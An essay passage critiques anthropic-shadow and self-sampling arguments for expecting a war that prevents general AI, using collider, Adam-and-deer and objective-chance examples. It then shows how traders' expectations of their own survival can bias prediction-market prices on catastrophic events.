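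This is the same mistake as arguing that surviving the Cold War gives no evidence about how dangerous it was. Unless the danger itself causes faults, a deadly collider has the same 20% chance of breaking down on each attempt as a safe one. Thirteen breakdowns in a row have a 1 in 1.2 billion chance whether or not the collider is deadly, so they leave the odds at a billion to one. They would be strong grounds for suspecting a design fault or sabotage, since either would make breakdowns much more likely.

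Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* discusses a strange consequence of the faulty reasoning, called "probability pumping". Engineers could decide to start the collider only if some other disaster happened, such as a nuclear terrorist attack. By the faulty reasoning, anyone who believed the collider was deadly would then expect that no attack had happened. In the same way, Karlin's readers are supposed to expect a war because general AI would kill them without one.

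In *Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider; A Proposal*, the physicists Nielsen and Ninomiya (2008) suggested a different reason why the collider might fail. In their model, the future can influence the past, and histories that contain many Higgs particles are unlikely to happen. The US Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, after workers had dug about a quarter of the tunnel, and they took this as weak evidence for the model.

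To test their model, Nielsen and Ninomiya suggested drawing a card, with perhaps a one in ten million chance that it would require the Large Hadron Collider to be restricted or closed. It would be hard to blame such a draw on politics or bad engineering. They described the model as extremely unlikely to be true. In a follow-up, *Card game restriction in LHC can only be successful!* (2009), they argued that the test would at first look like a success whatever card they drew.

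This model doesn't depend on observer selection, because it would apply even if Higgs particles were harmless to people. That also made it easier to test. The collider restarted in November 2009, physicists announced the discovery of Higgs particles in 2012, and it has since produced millions of them.

### Adam and the deer

Another commenter on Karlin's essay accused him of believing in "literal magic" under another name. Karlin comes close to agreeing, since he compares the anthropic shadow to prophecy in the *Wheel of Time* fantasy novels, where unlikely events keep happening because the villain must never win.

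Bostrom had already shown that SSA can lead to similar oddities. In one example, Adam and Eve are the only people who have ever lived, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam doesn't feel like hunting, so they firmly decide to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. On an ordinary morning, the chance of such a deer passing is 1 in 10,000.

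Adam's chance of being among the first two people is one in a billion if they have a child and there are eventually 2 billion people, but it is 100% if the deer comes and they never have children. SSA therefore favours the deer by a billion to one, which outweighs its prior chance of 1 in 10,000, so Adam should be 99.999% confident that the deer will come.

Bostrom denies that this gives Adam magical powers. Adam's decision not to hunt doesn't cause a deer to appear, and we would expect him to go hungry if he tried it. He would be reasoning correctly from what he knew, but his conclusion would be wrong because he was, very unusually, one of the first people. Bostrom still calls such results "deeply counterintuitive" and suggests looking for a better version of SSA.

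The deer example also shows that SSA is badly suited to Karlin's purpose. Adam expects an unlikely event that keeps the number of people small, whereas Karlin expects one that allows it to become enormous. If a war over Taiwan would save humanity, someone reasoning like Adam should expect the war not to happen.

### Chances that people already know

Many philosophers accept a rule that David Lewis called the Principal Principle. Roughly, if someone knows the chance of an event and has no special information about how it turned out, their confidence in it should equal that chance.

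Bostrom tests SSA against this rule with a scientist called Joe, who is alone in the universe. Joe builds a device with a 10% chance of producing a zero. If it produces anything else, another machine will make ten thousand clones of him. Under SSA, Joe should be about 99.9% confident of a zero, although he knows that the chance is 10%. Bostrom thinks Joe's confidence can differ from the known chance because Joe also knows his own place in the order of births, which the laws of physics don't include.

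In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) argues that the known chance should take precedence. In his example, there is a 50% chance that only 100 billion people will ever live and a 50% chance that 100 quadrillion will. Someone who learns that she is the 70 billionth should remain 50% confident that humanity will end early. On this view, Joe should be 10% confident of a zero, and Adam should go hunting.

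This is a good reply to anyone who thinks they know both the chance of a war and their own place in history, but it doesn't fully answer Karlin. Thomas's rule fixes someone's confidence directly only if they know who and when they are. If they might be one of many simulated copies, then under his theory they should give more weight to worlds with more copies, as under SIA. In the example with 1,000 copies of everyone now alive, he would also get 99%. That figure is doubtful because nobody has good grounds for assuming that survivors would make so many accurate simulations of us.

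The principle also applies only where there is an objective chance. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a device that will destroy humanity if some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. The digit is already fixed, so there may be no objective chance of its being even. Yet someone who reasoned as in the doomsday argument would become almost certain that it was even, without measuring anything. How hard general AI is to build may be more like that digit than like a coin toss. It would be just as strange to infer that difficulty from the number of humans born so far, and forecasters do better to use evidence from AI research.

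### Bets that nobody can collect

Traders' expectations about their own survival can distort prediction markets, and showing this requires no theory about random observers. In these markets, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. People usually take a price of 30 cents to mean that the event has about a 30% chance of happening. But a trader who expects to be dead if the event happens has little reason to buy the contract, however likely the event is.

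Suppose general AI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of killing everyone before a prediction market pays out. Of 100 possible futures, 70 have no general AI by then, 24 have general AI and survivors, and 6 have general AI and no survivors. Money is useless in those 6, so a trader who thinks only about her winnings can ignore them. She should pay at most 24/94 of a dollar, or about 26 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if general AI arrives by 2030.

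In general, her break-even price is the probability of the event given that she survives to collect. The table shows how far this can fall below a true probability of 30%.

| Chance that arrival kills everyone before the market pays | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30 cents |
| 10% | 28 cents |
| 20% | 26 cents |
| 50% | 18 cents |
| 90% | 4 cents |
| 100% | 0 cents |

The same effect makes prices too high for events that reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose an invasion of Taiwan has a 10% chance of happening this year and would lower this year's risk of extinction from 3% to 0.2%. Traders are then slightly more likely to be alive to collect if the invasion happens, so a contract on it is worth about 10.3 cents. That 0.3-cent difference would be too small to distinguish from the other uncertainties. In May 2025, Karlin found that Polymarket traders gave a 12% chance of an invasion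 by the end of that year. No invasion happened, but we can't tell from the price or the outcome whether this bias contributed to the 12%.

Other contracts that might be affected include those on nuclear detonations, new pandemics, an American debt default, American withdrawal from NATO, a fall in the value of the largest technology companies, and new AI safety laws. The direction of the bias isn't always clear. A safety law might mean that a government is being careful, which would make survival more likely, or that AI has become so frightening that the government had to act.

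Prediction markets can also underprice an event that would kill only some traders. If a pandemic has a 2% chance of happening and would kill half of all traders, a contract that pays $1 if it happens is worth only about 1 cent to someone who can't benefit after death. A nuclear war could also make dollars worthless to survivors, so a contract that pays in dollars would be a poor way to bet on one.

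The bias is usually small because many contracts last less than a year, and few traders expect to die in a catastrophe within that time. It disappears if the market pays out before the danger arrives. If general AI appeared in 2029 but killed nobody until 2035, anyone who had bet on its arrival by 2030 would have years to spend the money. Traders may also care about the stake they could have spent before a disaster, or may not think about extinction. In either case, the price would be closer to the true probability.

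For a contract on general AI, a reader can reverse the calculation. If the price is p and traders think there is a chance d that arrival would kill them before they could collect, the probability they give to its arrival is

p/(1 − d + pd)

A price of 30 cents and a 20% risk of death thus imply a probability of about 35%. The risk in this formula is the one traders believe in, not the reader's own. Someone who is 90% sure that general AI would be fatal can't conclude that the price understates the chance of an imminent arrival if most traders think general AI would be harmless. Contracts on earlier milestones, such as an AI system's score on a difficult test, are more informative because traders expect to be alive to collect on them.
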